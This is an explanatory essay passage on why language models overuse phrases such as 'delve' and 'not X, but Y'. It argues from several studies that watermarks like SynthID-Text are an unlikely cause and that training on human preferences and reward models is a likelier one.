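In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward investigated one of the best-known examples almost two years before OpenAI began to watermark ChatGPT's text. *Antislop* (2025) found that an open model from Mistral used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 writing prompts. In June 2026, the blog slhck.info listed "It's not X, it's Y" among Claude's typical phrases, but Claude's text had no watermark until August.

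The way watermarks work also makes them an unlikely cause. Suppose a model is writing "This isn't a setback, it's an opportunity". SynthID-Text uses a key and the words just before "it's" to help determine which words to favour next, so it might favour "it's" after "setback" but not after a different word. Over many sentences, the watermark would favour the construction about as often as it worked against it.

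A watermark with a fixed green list could make a model overuse particular words. If "quietly" were on the list and δ were 2, the watermark could make the word up to 7.4 times as likely in every text. But another company's key would produce a different list, whereas people report many of the same mannerisms in models from different companies. Neither SynthID-Text nor OpenAI's textGrain uses a fixed green list.

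A fixed watermark key can still favour one word after one exact phrase. Outsiders can easily mistake a model's own habits for this effect, so a strong preference for a word is weak evidence of a watermark. Desyatirikov asked Claude Fable to write a forty-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The probability of the most favoured fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. In a similar test, an open model without a watermark showed a range of 59 points.

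Zamaraeva and colleagues counted how often "rather than" appears in 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. They also had language models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given 200 abstracts from 2019, the older GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per 1,000 words and GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times, compared with 0.11 in the original papers.

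OpenAI's API adds a watermark only if the customer turns it on, so a watermark is unlikely to explain GPT-6-sol's high rate. The Claude models in the study used the phrase in nearly every paper, but less often than GPT-6-sol, even though the newest Claude models have a watermark.

Training is a better explanation, though researchers disagree about which part is responsible. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, points to the advertising and motivational posts in web training data, where "This is not a course. It is a journey" is a familiar pattern. Boggia has not measured how much of the training text this makes up. For em-dashes, 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* quotes Goedecke's theory that models use them because they were trained on classic literature, but Goedecke also writes that nobody really knows the cause.

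After a model has learned from existing text, companies usually train it further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. If raters slightly favour a phrase, the model may learn to use it constantly. According to Boggia's summary, Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the model's architecture, the sampling method or the raw training text was responsible for the overuse of "delve" and similar words. Their results were consistent with human feedback playing a role, but did not prove it. The sampling result is relevant here because watermarks change how a model samples words.

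Peng and colleagues tested the preference explanation on the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people did. About half of the uses they examined were correct but unnecessary, either because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the answer had already made the point. They then gave these unnecessary uses to five reward models, programs that score answers during training. Three scored "not X, but Y" higher than "Y, not X" in 68 to 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth showed the same tendency more weakly, and the fifth tended to score the reverse order higher.

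In two public collections of preference data, the answers raters chose were also more likely to contain the construction than those they rejected, by 15 per cent in one collection and 27 per cent in the other. In every open model family that Peng and colleagues examined, use of the construction rose when developers trained the model on example answers. It rose again in the two families where they could examine a later version trained on preferences.

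This evidence explains the direction of the change better than its size. Most of the open models still used the construction less often than people did. Zamaraeva and colleagues also found no increase in the English phrase "rather than" across successive training stages of Tülu 3, one of the model families in which the Mandarin construction became more common. They suspect commercial companies' preference data are responsible. These data are not public, so a controlled experiment would have to train the same model with and without the suspect examples.

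Users can reduce some of these habits with a prompt. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction cut the "not X, but Y" family of phrases by half to almost three quarters. This suggests that the habit comes mainly from the model's probabilities, which instructions can change. If a watermark only changed the random draw, a user's instruction would not change which constructions the watermark favoured.

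The style of AI-generated text may also be changing how people write and speak. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Juzek, whose students found something similar, cautions that it is very hard to prove that AI caused the change. If it did, the style of unmarked AI text has already affected human language more visibly than any watermark is known to have.
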